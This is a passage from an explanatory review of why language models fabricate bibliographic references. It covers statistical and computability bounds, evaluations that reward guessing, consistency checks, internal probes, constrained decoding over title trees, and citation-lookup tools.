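A judge can fail because the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, or because the model is too limited to represent the difference between valid and invalid items. If no setting of a model's weights could separate real titles from invented ones, the model would have to fabricate some references even if every paper had appeared many times in the training data. The theory can therefore apply to references, but the minimum rate of fabrication would depend on the model and could fall as models improve.

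Kalai and colleagues also extend the once-seen bound to prompts that each have one right answer, as in Galactica's tests, and to the answer "I don't know". The minimum is again close to the share of training examples whose prompt appears once with a real answer. Putting "I don't know" in the training data does not remove this minimum, because a calibrated model will use the phrase only about as often as it appears in the data.

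The new bound needs far more data to be informative. Its main error term is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N examples. At 1,000 examples the term is about 2.4, which is larger than any possible rate, so the bound gives no information about the toy bibliography. At a million examples the term is 0.12, so a once-seen share of 30% guarantees a fabrication rate of at least about 18%.

### Tests that reward guessing

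These results describe base models. Companies train their chat models further, partly to reduce false answers, and Kalai and colleagues have a different explanation for why such models still guess. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Guessing is always the better strategy, so developers who choose between models by their scores will tend to choose ones that guess.

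"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten widely used tests and reports that nine give no credit for "I don't know". It proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, a guess at a reference with a 30% chance of being right is worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so the model should decline.

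Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on 4,326 factual questions with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores when a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

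This shows that scoring can discourage a useful safeguard and that the models guess too readily even when told the penalty for a wrong answer. It doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from past tests, which would require comparing models trained under different scoring rules. The argument also can't explain Galactica's fabricated references, because according to Taylor the demo ran a base model. It fits GPT-4.1 and other chat models better.

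### The computability argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves a separate theorem, which has much weaker consequences for references despite the paper's stronger title. The paper defines a hallucination as any output that differs from the one correct answer, then constructs a set of correct answers such that every model in a given list gets at least one of them wrong.

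The construction uses *diagonalisation*, a method from set theory. If we number all the models and all the possible prompts, we can define the correct answer to prompt 0 as something other than model 0's output, the correct answer to prompt 1 as something other than model 1's output, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once, whatever its size, design or training data.

Because one error per model would hardly matter, Xu and colleagues change the construction so that each model makes infinitely many errors. The correct answer to each prompt now differs from the outputs of all models up to that prompt's number, so model 5 is wrong on prompt 5 and every later prompt.

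Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. A model that failed on every prompt longer than a billion characters would fail on infinitely many prompts, but no user would notice. They prove that with enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some knowledge of how long prompts tend to be, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as one likes. They argue that when real models fail, the cause must be the data or the algorithm.

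Their proof doesn't show that low error rates are practical, though. It assumes nothing about how answers relate to one another, so the amount of data required could be enormous. Neither theorem predicts how often a real model will fabricate a reference. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work offers little insight into probabilities and doesn't explain errors on problems that a model can compute.

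Checking a reference is one of those problems. The number of published papers is finite, and a program can look up a title in a catalogue almost instantly. Xu and colleagues expect today's models to fail on much harder tasks, such as listing every string of a given length. The diagonal construction also defines the truth specifically to defeat the models, and real bibliographies aren't compiled that way.

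### What the theorems leave open

None of these results proves that a working system has to fabricate references. Kalai and colleagues say in OpenAI's summary of their work that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Their paper describes a program that never hallucinates but isn't calibrated. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know".

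A system can also look up references in a list. Kalai and Vempala think their analysis supports looking facts up in a database while the model writes, even if the database contains nothing beyond the training data. Xu and colleagues say that their main theorem doesn't apply to models with access to external knowledge. But Kalai and colleagues note that lookup doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model can still score points by guessing when the search finds nothing.

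Lowering the temperature is another way to abandon calibration. Suppose a calibrated model gives a famous paper a probability of 5% and spreads 30% evenly over a billion invented titles. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities before rescaling them. The famous paper's value becomes 0.0025, while the values for all the invented titles add up to less than one ten-billionth, so the model almost never fabricates a title. But real systems apply the temperature to one token at a time, so invented titles that share their opening words can together still be more likely than a real one.

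Giving up calibration makes a low fabrication rate possible but doesn't guarantee it, since a badly calibrated model could also fabricate every reference it writes. For references, though, there is little reason to want calibration. Predictive text on a phone should allow for sentences nobody has written before, but a person asking for a reference never wants a guess at the title of an unseen paper.

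Many chat models may no longer be well calibrated. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards. If the same is true of references, the once-seen bound may be only a weak constraint on current products.

### Citation counts and correct references

The once-seen bound limits an overall rate, but the reasoning behind it suggests that models should get references to rare papers wrong most often. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) tested this using citation counts as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in training data. GPT-4.1 recommended five papers on each of 20 computer science topics, and Niimi checked all 100 on Google Scholar and found that 19 did not exist.

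For the 81 real papers, Niimi used a language model to measure how similar each generated reference was to the true record. Similarity correlated strongly (0.75) with the logarithm of the citation count and came close to its maximum above roughly 1,000 citations. This fits the prediction, but it concerns only the accuracy of details in references to real papers. The measure leaves out the 19 fabricated references, because a paper that doesn't exist has no true record to compare against.

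Niimi also split the references at the median of 818 citations and scored each 2 if fully correct, 1 if partly wrong and 0 if fabricated. The highly cited group averaged 1.245 and the less cited group 0.725, a statistically significant difference. But the test covered all 100 references, including the fabricated ones, which presumably counted as having no citations and so went into the lower group.

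The published averages are consistent with groups of 49 and 51 references. If the groups were those sizes and the lower one contained all 19 fabrications, its real papers averaged 1.16. Nearly all of the difference between the groups would then come from the fabrications, so the test would be poor evidence that citation counts matter.

A better test starts with a known paper and checks whether the model can name it. In Galactica's comparison, which used this test, the title model's fabrication rate fell from more than half for the rarest papers to zero for the most mentioned ones.

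The same group sizes imply that 37 of the 49 references to highly cited papers contained at least one error. Many of these errors barely lower the similarity score, because a reference with a wrong page number or a missing co-author still looks much like the true one. A paper with more than 818 citations has almost certainly appeared many times in GPT-4.1's training data, so the once-seen bound can't explain these errors. Limited capacity or the prompt might explain them, since the prompt allowed the model to leave uncertain fields blank but required five papers on every topic.

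## Whether a model can tell that a reference is fabricated

Kalai and colleagues proved that a calibrated model must fabricate references if it is bad at judging which ones are real, but their proof does not show how well actual models can do this. If a model's answers or internal states distinguish real references from invented ones, developers could filter out the invented ones by asking the same model a second question, or train it further to withhold them, without consulting a catalogue. Otherwise, the information has to come from outside the model.

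### Two ways to question a model

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues tested six models: GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. They picked 200 computer science topics at random and asked each model for five existing titles per topic, or 1,000 titles per model. They then searched Bing for each title in quotation marks and counted it as fabricated if nothing came up. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99. By this count, GPT-4 fabricated 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6%, and the other four models between 66% and 77%.

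Each model then judged its own titles, without a search, in two ways:

- A *direct query* asks whether the work exists. The team used three wordings and took ten answers to each. The score is the share of answers that contain "yes".
- An *indirect query* asks who wrote the work. The team asked three times in separate sessions, then had the same model estimate how far the lists of authors overlapped. The score is the average overlap.

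The indirect query borrows from police interviewing, where detectives question witnesses separately and compare their accounts. One example is the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". To the direct question, the model answered yes. To the question about authors, it named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session, Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another, and Mark Braverman with three co-authors in a third. No name appears twice, so the overlap is zero and the test flags the title. (Rao and Yehudayoff did write a textbook called "Communication Complexity and Applications", which probably explains the second answer.)

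If the model gives author list i a probability of pᵢ, two independent answers agree with probability

P(agree) = Σ pᵢ²

Two sampled answers match with probability about 0.9 if the model puts 95% of its probability on one author list, and 0.1 if ten lists are equally likely. The test therefore measures how concentrated the model's answers are. Concentrated answers usually go with a real work, but not always. The test also needs random sampling, because greedy decoding would give the same authors every time and every title would pass.

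Agrawal and colleagues summarise the results with the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen fabricated one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For GPT-4, the AUC was 0.878 with the indirect query and 0.887 with the simplest direct query. The indirect query was clearly better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama, and combining direct and indirect queries did best for every model. Neither kind of query worked well on GPT-3 or the two smaller Llamas.

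The paper also lists indirect scores for random samples of 30 real and 30 fabricated titles from two of the models. Sorted by score, they come out like this:

| Titles | Score of 0 | Between 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, real | 2 | 7 | 21 |
| GPT-4, fabricated | 26 | 1 | 3 |
| ChatGPT, real | 8 | 5 | 17 |
| ChatGPT, fabricated | 23 | 6 | 1 |

A program that kept only titles scoring 0.5 or more would keep roughly 372 of GPT-4's 532 real titles and 47 of its 468 fabricated ones. Fabrications would fall from 47% of the list to about 11%, but the program would also discard about 160 real titles. These numbers are rough because they are based on samples of 30.

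Agrawal and colleagues conclude that fabrication is at least partly a problem of how models generate text, since the same weights can produce a better answer. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) interprets their result the same way. That seems right for well-known works. GPT-4 scored a perfect 1 on real titles that include standard textbooks such as "Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning" and "Database System Concepts". But it scored 0 on "Concurrent Separation Logic for Pipelined Parallelization", which is also real. GPT-4 could write that title but couldn't name its authors consistently, so the test can't distinguish it from a fabricated title.

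### Newer models

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested twelve newer models, from 2025 and 2026, using a direct query and no search tools. Each model read a complete bibliography entry and labelled it valid, hallucinated or uncertain. The main set has 513 real entries, mostly for machine learning papers from 2021 to 2023, and 606 false ones. Most of the false entries are real ones with some detail altered, so the models were mostly judging planted errors rather than references they had generated themselves.

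The last column below is calculated by assuming that half the references in a list are fabricated. It shows the fabricated share of the references that remain after the model's check.

| Model | False entries caught | Real entries rejected | False share after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 22% |
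| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 36% |

The two Claude models would remove most of the false entries, but also about one in six real ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught just as many false entries, but mainly because it rejected nearly everything. The prompt may encourage this, since it lists fourteen ways an entry can be false. In a smaller test, changing the wording moved a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

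Results were worse on the entries that most resemble ordinary fabrications. Language models, mainly GPT-5.1, wrote 90 of the false entries. GPT-5.1 caught 65.6% of these, compared with 84.6% of the altered entries, so it accepted about a third of a set that it had largely written itself. (It wrote them on request. Errors that arise while a model is trying to recall a paper could be easier or harder to catch.)

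Most models wrongly rejected real papers much more often when the papers were recent, which suggests that they treat unfamiliar papers as nonexistent. On 300 papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's false alarm rate rose to 75.9%. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected only 7.3% and 12.0%, about the same as for older papers in that round of testing, but their training ended later and may have included some of the new papers. An extra test by Kim and colleagues suggests that Opus 4.7 relied on better judgement rather than memory, though they call the evidence preliminary.

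In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser ran the nearest recent equivalent of the indirect query, sending each request for references to ten models three times. Titles that a model gave in only one of its three replies matched a database record 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for titles it gave in at least two. This result supports the idea behind the 2023 test, and it comes from much newer models. Filtering out titles that appear only once takes little compute, but more than a quarter of the discarded titles are real.

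### Signals inside the model

Asking a model questions shows only what it will write, so other researchers look at the numbers it computes along the way. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that break these numbers into *features*, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. They tested two of Google's Gemma 2 models with questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

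Across all four entity types, some features responded almost only to known entities and others almost only to unknown ones. One "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to the film "20 Angry Men", while a "known" feature responded to the correct names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and removing that feature's direction from the weights made it decline far fewer. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

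None of those questions involved papers, but a case study by Anthropic (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) did. Its researchers traced the computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default in any chat. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress these default features, which lets the model answer.

The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Josh Batson, a colleague of theirs, and it declined. When they switched on the "known answer" features, it made up an answer. For the better-known Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline.

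The reference in this example is wrong rather than fabricated, and two prompts are limited evidence. The researchers also had to change the features by large amounts, and some of their interventions failed. Still, the example suggests why such a signal may not protect references. The signal responded to the person in the question, but the model needed to know a particular paper. A request for papers on a familiar topic contains no unfamiliar name, so presumably nothing would stop the model from answering. A shorter update from August 2025 on the Transformer Circuits Thread adds that role-playing as a child strengthens an "I don't know" feature even when the model can answer the question, so the feature evidently responds to more than missing knowledge.

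Chen and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, to detect wrong fields in references written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On topics the probes had not seen, the AUC was between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the field. But a probe trained on one field did no better than chance on the others (AUC 0.46 to 0.59), so the model doesn't seem to have a general signal that a reference is false.

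A probe might also pick up clues visible in the text. Naser trained a classifier only on the text of references, using features such as the number of authors and whether the entry includes "et al.", and reached an AUC of 0.876. The two figures come from different data, but they are close enough to raise doubt about how much the probes rely on stored knowledge. Testing both methods on the same references would help settle this.

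Chen and colleagues also looked for individual neurons whose activity was associated with errors, and found 30 to 224 per field. Switching off the title neurons raised title accuracy from 76.3% to 82.8%, and switching off the author neurons raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%. Each condition covered about 100 references, so each gain amounts to six or seven references. Switching off the venue neurons slightly lowered venue accuracy. Amplifying the title neurons fourfold cut title accuracy to 4.7%, but accuracy in every other field collapsed too, which looks more like general damage than a specific effect on fabrication.

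All of these runs used greedy decoding, so sampling temperature can't explain the unmodified model's errors.

### Fabrications that stay the same

Consistency checks fail when a model repeats a false answer. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and in all three sessions attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real textbook called "Introduction to Operations Research". ChatGPT invented "Design and Implementation of Digital Libraries: Technological Challenges and Solutions", which also extends the title of a real work and got a perfect consistency score.

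In these cases the invented title is so close to a real one that the model names the real authors. Nearly all the probability in the formula then falls on one author list, as it would for a genuine book. Direct queries have the same weakness. In HALLMARK, titles that differ from a real one by a word or two were among the hardest errors for almost every model to detect, along with swapped authors.

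Agrawal and colleagues suggest adding questions about the year or venue, but a model that gives a fabricated title a real book's authors could easily give it that book's year and publisher too. Asking instead what Hillier and Lieberman wrote might work better, since the model would probably give the real title and expose the mismatch. An outside index would catch the error with one lookup.

A fabricated reference could also become consistent if enough published papers repeat it and a later model trains on them. This seems uncommon so far, at least in medicine, where Topaz and colleagues found that models rarely reproduced parts of fabrications already in the literature and generally made up different ones.

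### Training a model to decline

A model that can tell real references from invented ones, even imperfectly, could learn to leave out the doubtful ones. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that gives a model some reward for answering "I don't know". A moderate reward considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models, and the size of the reward controlled the trade-off. The tests included mathematics problems but no references.

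No published experiment seems to have trained a model to abstain on references and then counted how many correct references it withheld. Naser's audit offers an indirect estimate. Naser asked each model for at least eight papers, but only ones it was "confident exist". GPT-5-mini gave fewer than half as many references as the older GPT-4o-mini, and Naser suspects that OpenAI trained GPT-5-mini to cite only when its confidence is high.

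| Matching rule | GPT-4o-mini: real | GPT-4o-mini: unmatched | GPT-5-mini: real | GPT-5-mini: unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4,282 | 3,542 | 3,149 | 406 |
| Looser | 6,519 | 1,305 | 3,224 | 331 |

Under the looser rule, the newer model gives 75% fewer unmatched references than the older one, but also half as many real ones. The trade-off looks better under the strict rule, with 89% fewer unmatched references and only 26% fewer real ones. The looser rule is probably more accurate, because a web check confirmed 71 of 75 references that only it accepts. The two models differ in many ways besides caution, so caution may account for only part of the gap.

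The withheld references are probably to more obscure papers. The median real reference from GPT-5-mini had 1,036 citations, compared with 743 for GPT-4o-mini. A model that cites only when it is confident will tend to leave out the obscure papers that a researcher is least likely to find without help.

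## Limiting citations to documents that exist

A list of real documents can show whether a cited work exists, which a model cannot reliably judge on its own. *Constrained decoding* needs only the documents' titles and prevents the model from generating any other title as it writes. Lookup after generation compares each finished reference with full bibliographic records. Citing from retrieved documents also requires their text, which a search adds to the model's input before the model writes.

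### A prefix tree with three titles

De Cao, Izacard and colleagues (2020), in *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval*, introduced constrained decoding over titles with GENRE, a system that reads a text and writes the title of the Wikipedia article it refers to. GENRE stores the allowed titles in a *prefix tree*. Titles that begin with the same tokens share a branch, which splits where they differ. For the papers "Random Forests", "Deep Forest" and "Deep Learning", with each word as one token, the tree looks like this:

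```
start ── Random ── Forests ── end
     └── Deep ──── Forest ─── end
              └─── Learning ─ end
```

Suppose a model has to cite a source for the claim that averaging many randomised decision trees improves accuracy. The right title is "Random Forests". With greedy decoding, the software proceeds as follows:

1. The model gives "Deep" a probability of 40% and "Random" 30%, and spreads the other 30% over words that begin no title on the list. The software sets those words to zero, which is *masking*. It then divides the two remaining probabilities by their total of 70% so that they add up to 1 again, which is *renormalising*. "Deep" now has 57% and "Random" 43%.
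2. The software picks "Deep".
3. The model gives "Trees" 80%, "Forest" 16% and "Learning" 4%. No listed title begins with "Deep Trees", so the software masks "Trees" and renormalises. "Forest" now has 80% and "Learning" 20%.
4. The software picks "Forest". Only the end token can follow, so the reference is finished.

The result is "Deep Forest", a real paper about a different method. Without the tree, the model would have started a title with "Deep Trees", which is not on the list. Constrained decoding prevented a fabricated reference here, but the model still cited the wrong paper.

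The model was not actually short of knowledge here. It strongly preferred "Random Forests" to the other two titles, as the probabilities of the complete titles show:

| Title | Model's own probability | Share among the three titles | Probability with masking and renormalising at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Forests | 27% | 77% | 43% |
| Deep Forest | 6.4% | 18% | 46% |
| Deep Learning | 1.6% | 5% | 11% |

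(The 27% assumes that "Forests" follows "Random" with a probability of 90%.) The third column is the fair way to restrict the model to the list:

P(title | list) = P(title) / Σ P(each listed title)

Masking one step at a time gives a different answer, because most of the 40% probability for "Deep" came from a title that the tree blocks at a later step. By then, the software has already chosen "Deep" and can't go back to "Random".

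Beam search, which keeps several partial titles at each step, can avoid the mistake. With two beams, both "Deep" and "Random" remain after the first step. The software should then compare the model's original probabilities and choose "Random Forests" (27%) over "Deep Forest" (6.4%). If it compares the renormalised probabilities, it will still choose "Deep Forest" (46%) over "Random Forests" (43%). De Cao and colleagues tried GENRE both ways and found that masking without renormalising worked better.

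### Why better training may not fix it

*Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even an ideal model has this problem. The proof takes a model with exact relevance estimates for every possible document and restricts it to a random selection of them. The model's probability for an opening token still covers every document that begins with it, including those outside the selection.

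If all documents are equally relevant, the error at the opening token is at least roughly

0.05 / k^(r−1)

for a large vocabulary of k tokens and a selection of k^r documents. The error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities agree. The minimum is 0.05 when there are as many documents as tokens, and it shrinks quickly for larger selections because documents then fill the branches more evenly. It is higher when relevance is concentrated on a few documents, as it usually is when a sentence calls for one particular paper.

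The proof assumes that the model was trained on a wider range of documents than the list contains. If the model is trained and used on the same list, it can learn not to predict other titles, and this source of error disappears. That favours systems trained on their own collection, but a list of papers changes every day, so the training list soon differs from the current one.

Beam search can also lose the right identifier when the list is long, because it keeps only the most probable partial identifiers. Mekonnen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Decoding?*, explain that once the search drops the opening of the right identifier, it cannot recover that identifier later. They tested a remedy that scores whole documents in one quick pass, then adds a bonus to openings that lead to high-scoring documents. In the example, a high score for "Random Forests" would help keep "Random" in the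 search. The published gains held up in their tests, but typing errors in a query could change the results of the quick pass so much that the bonus was little help.

A simpler response is to keep more beams. *GRAFT* (2026), a system for finding scientific papers, uses 50 and returns all 50 results, which suits a reader who wants a list of candidates better than a writer who needs one reference. When several papers share an identifier, *GRAFT* lists all of them. Titles would need the same treatment, since "Deep Learning" is the name of both a well-known article and a textbook.

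### Scaling up to millions of titles

De Cao and colleagues fitted a tree of about 6 million Wikipedia titles into 600 megabytes. The running time depends on the number of beams and the length of the titles, not on how many titles there are. Adding a document only requires adding its title to the tree.

They also tested how much the tree contributed, including on a task where the system had to name the Wikipedia article for a marked word or phrase. The score was *F1*, which combines precision (the share of the system's answers that are right) with recall (the share of right answers it finds). GENRE averaged 88.8 with a shortlist of candidates for each question, 85.1 without the shortlist, and 79.6 without any constraint. Most of the performance therefore came from what the model had learned. Wikipedia titles are an easy case, though, since they average only six tokens and often appear in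 the text.

GENRE could also switch the tree on and off within a text. In one mode, it copied a sentence such as "In 1503, Leonardo began painting the Mona Lisa" and added a link after each name. Brackets marked the start and end of each link, and the software applied the tree only between them. Galactica's citation tokens could have marked where to apply a tree in the same way. Its corpus had eight times as many papers as GENRE had titles. If paper titles are about three times as long as GENRE's, a tree of them would take up very roughly 15 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary server's memory.

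Taylor has a point about implementation, since such a tree would have prevented every fabricated reference between citation tokens in Galactica's public demo. For little-known papers, though, it would often have replaced the fabricated reference with a real but wrong one, as Galactica's ID codes did, and the user would still not have received the paper they asked for.

*CitePretrain* restricted its models to citing titles in its collection, and one of their errors closely resembles the worked example. A model correctly gave 19 May 2023 as the date of the last game in Copenhagen's basketball season, but Huang and colleagues report that it cited the general Wikipedia article "Copenhagen" instead of the fact's source, "Intramural Sports: A Growing Trend in Copenhagen". The model may have made this error because "Copenhagen" is a far more natural way to start that reference than "Intramural".

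Constrained decoding also has no built-in way to omit a reference, so the software produces a title even when the right paper is missing from the list. In the worked example, the three listed titles together had only 35% of the model's probability, and the other 65% was on text outside the list. A program could leave out the reference when this total is low. With millions of titles, it can't compute the exact total, but the combined probability of the titles that survive the beam search gives a minimum.

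### Looking up a finished reference

Constrained decoding requires control over the model's choice of tokens, which users of commercial chat models generally lack. Anyone can check a finished reference, though. CiteCheck, a 2026 program by Khajavi and colleagues, does it in four steps:

1. It splits the reference into title, authors, year and any identifiers.
2. It searches arXiv, Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for the work, and tries a web search if they fail.
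3. It rejects candidates whose titles are too different.
4. A language model compares the reference with the best candidate and gives a score from 0 to 10. A score below 1.25 means fabricated, 7.25 or more means correct, and anything between means a real work with wrong details.

The title comparison uses the formula

similarity = 100 × (1 − edits / length of the longer title)

where "edits" is the smallest number of single characters that one must add, remove or change to turn one title into the other. "Random Forest" has a similarity of 93 to "Random Forests", while "Deep Forest" has a similarity of 50.

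Khajavi and colleagues tested CiteCheck on physics references. They left some unchanged and had GPT-4o-mini alter details in others and replace the rest with invented works. The table gives F1 scores on 792 test references for CiteCheck and for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model CiteCheck uses for its comparisons.

| Method | Fabricated | Wrong details | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search | 82.1 | 58.2 | 65.7 |
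| Claude Sonnet 4.6, web search | 91.6 | 74.3 | 77.5 |
| CiteCheck, databases only | 93.3 | 72.7 | 80.1 |
| CiteCheck, databases and web search | 98.3 | 81.7 | 86.1 |

Outside information made the largest difference, but a search result doesn't prove that a work exists, because searches often return something even for an invented one. The benchmark contained 326 fabricated references, and the search returned nothing for only 195 of all 982 references. A program that accepted any reference with a search result would therefore have accepted at least 131 of the fabricated ones (40%).

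The score of 98.3 is probably optimistic. Khajavi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to put at least one made-up name into each invented title, such as "HelioTrace" in "Temporal Dynamics of Quantum Gravitational Waves Using the HelioTrace Method". A search for that name should find nothing, but models that cite from memory often produce titles much closer to real ones. Physics is also an easy field to check, since 85% of the original references led to arXiv.

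### False alarms

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five lookup tools on three scholarly documents. They had checked all 104 references by hand and found 33 that were fabricated or had problems such as mismatched authors or a wrong DOI.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
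| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

HalRef flagged real references at about the same rate as problem ones, so its flags carried almost no information in this test. RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the good references. In a list of 100 references with one bad entry, a tool with RefChecker's rates would flag about 51, about 50 of them wrongly.

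Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors partly to gaps in the databases and partly to the difficulty of extracting references from PDFs. CiteCheck's test avoided the extraction problem by supplying each reference as clean text. With only three documents, one badly formatted reference list could also have distorted the results considerably.

By contrast, *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) reports false alarms on fewer than five of 1,212 references, a rate below 0.5%. The same audit failed to verify, or found problems with, 8.3% of the references in a set of papers published in PLOS journals. If some of those were real works that the databases don't list, the actual false alarm rate was higher.

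### Correcting references instead of rejecting them

A lookup can also replace wrong details with correct ones. Rao and Callison-Burch tried this on the bibliography entries from their test of three models with web search. Their program, clibib, fetches records from a server run by the reference manager Zotero, or from Crossref if that server finds nothing. If the record's title was similar enough to the title in the model's entry, the model received both, with instructions to prefer the record.

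The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revision fixed 52.3% of the wrong fields and introduced errors into 0.8% of the correct ones. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead had to call clibib themselves while searching, the figures were 43.4% and 4.8%.

Two features of the test favor the revision method. The software looked up each paper using a web address, DOI or title from the benchmark's records, which usually identified the right paper. A model that calls clibib itself has to find the right paper first. Rao and Callison-Burch also used clibib to compile many of the correct answers, so the corrections and the answer key often came from the same database.

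A database can supply the correct details of a paper, but the model must first identify which paper the user wanted. When GPT-5 chose what to look up, it fixed 15.1% of the details it had taken from a different paper, compared with 57.1% when the lookup was based on the benchmark's records.

When the models called clibib, 11.1% of lookups found nothing, although every paper in the test was real. The failure rate was 2.8% in quantum computing and 18.2% in artificial intelligence, where many workshop papers and preprints have no DOI. A rule that discarded a reference after one failed lookup would reject many real papers. Repeated attempts help, since the models eventually got a record for 97.9% of entries.

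### Markers that point to retrieved documents

Software can avoid most wrong details by never letting the model write them. The librarian Aaron Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes a method for academic search tools:

1. A search returns passages from a database, each labelled with a short code.
2. The model writes its answer and puts only the code after a claim, as in "Singapore's oldest public branch library is in Queenstown [UniqueID-XXXX]".
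3. Ordinary software checks that the code belongs to one of the retrieved passages.
4. The software replaces the code with the full reference from the database.

This is a return to ID-based references, which worked badly when Galactica had to memorize which code belonged to which paper. Here the list of codes is short, and each code appears next to the passage it identifies, so the model only has to copy it. If the model writes a code that isn't on the list, software can always detect the error.

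The remaining errors in authors, years and page numbers come from the database. Tay gives the example of Google Scholar, which sometimes shows the wrong year after merging a preprint with the published version.

GopherCite, a 2022 system, combined its answers with short, verified quotations from retrieved documents and learned to abstain when it was unsure. Huang and colleagues describe it as an example of attribution to specific passages. A quotation lets readers judge the evidence without opening the source, though a passage quoted out of context can still mislead them.

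*ReCite* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a special token, [#CITE#], to the vocabulary of a small language model. The token only marks where a reference belongs, whereas Galactica's start token prompted the model to write a title from memory. Other parts of *ReCite* then work out search terms and query Semantic Scholar. Citation tokens are rare compared with ordinary words, so a model can score well in training by almost never writing one. *ReCite* therefore gives errors on the token extra weight.

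### Does searching end fabrication?

Searching a database of real papers nearly eliminates fabricated references. *ReCite* describes fabrication as impossible by construction in its system, because every candidate comes from a real database. Aaron Tay cites a 2023 thesis that found no fabricated references from Scopus AI, Elicit or SciSpace, three early tools of this kind.

Searching the open web is less safe, because web pages contain fabricated references too. Tay investigated a fabricated reference that had 43 citations on Google Scholar. When he asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it confidently said that the paper existed and pointed to a journal's web page that only cited the same nonexistent paper. The paid version sometimes recognised the fake, but its answers changed with the wording of the prompt.

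Some of the works citing this reference are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a person may have created it by mistake, though Tay notes that these are poor-quality sources whose dates may be wrong. Google Scholar makes such errors look more credible because it can create an entry, marked "[CITATION]", for a reference that matches no document, and then count citations to that entry. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar don't appear to do this, but they may still match a garbled reference to the wrong paper, which links a fabricated reference to a real work's record.

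The models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested also searched the open web. Only 1.8% of the fields in their entries were invented, with page numbers the most affected. But the prompts supplied a real title and first author, so the models had little opportunity to invent a whole work. A request for "some papers on" a topic would be a harder test. Audits of chat models without search often use such requests, and their results are not directly comparable with these.

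### Real papers in the wrong places

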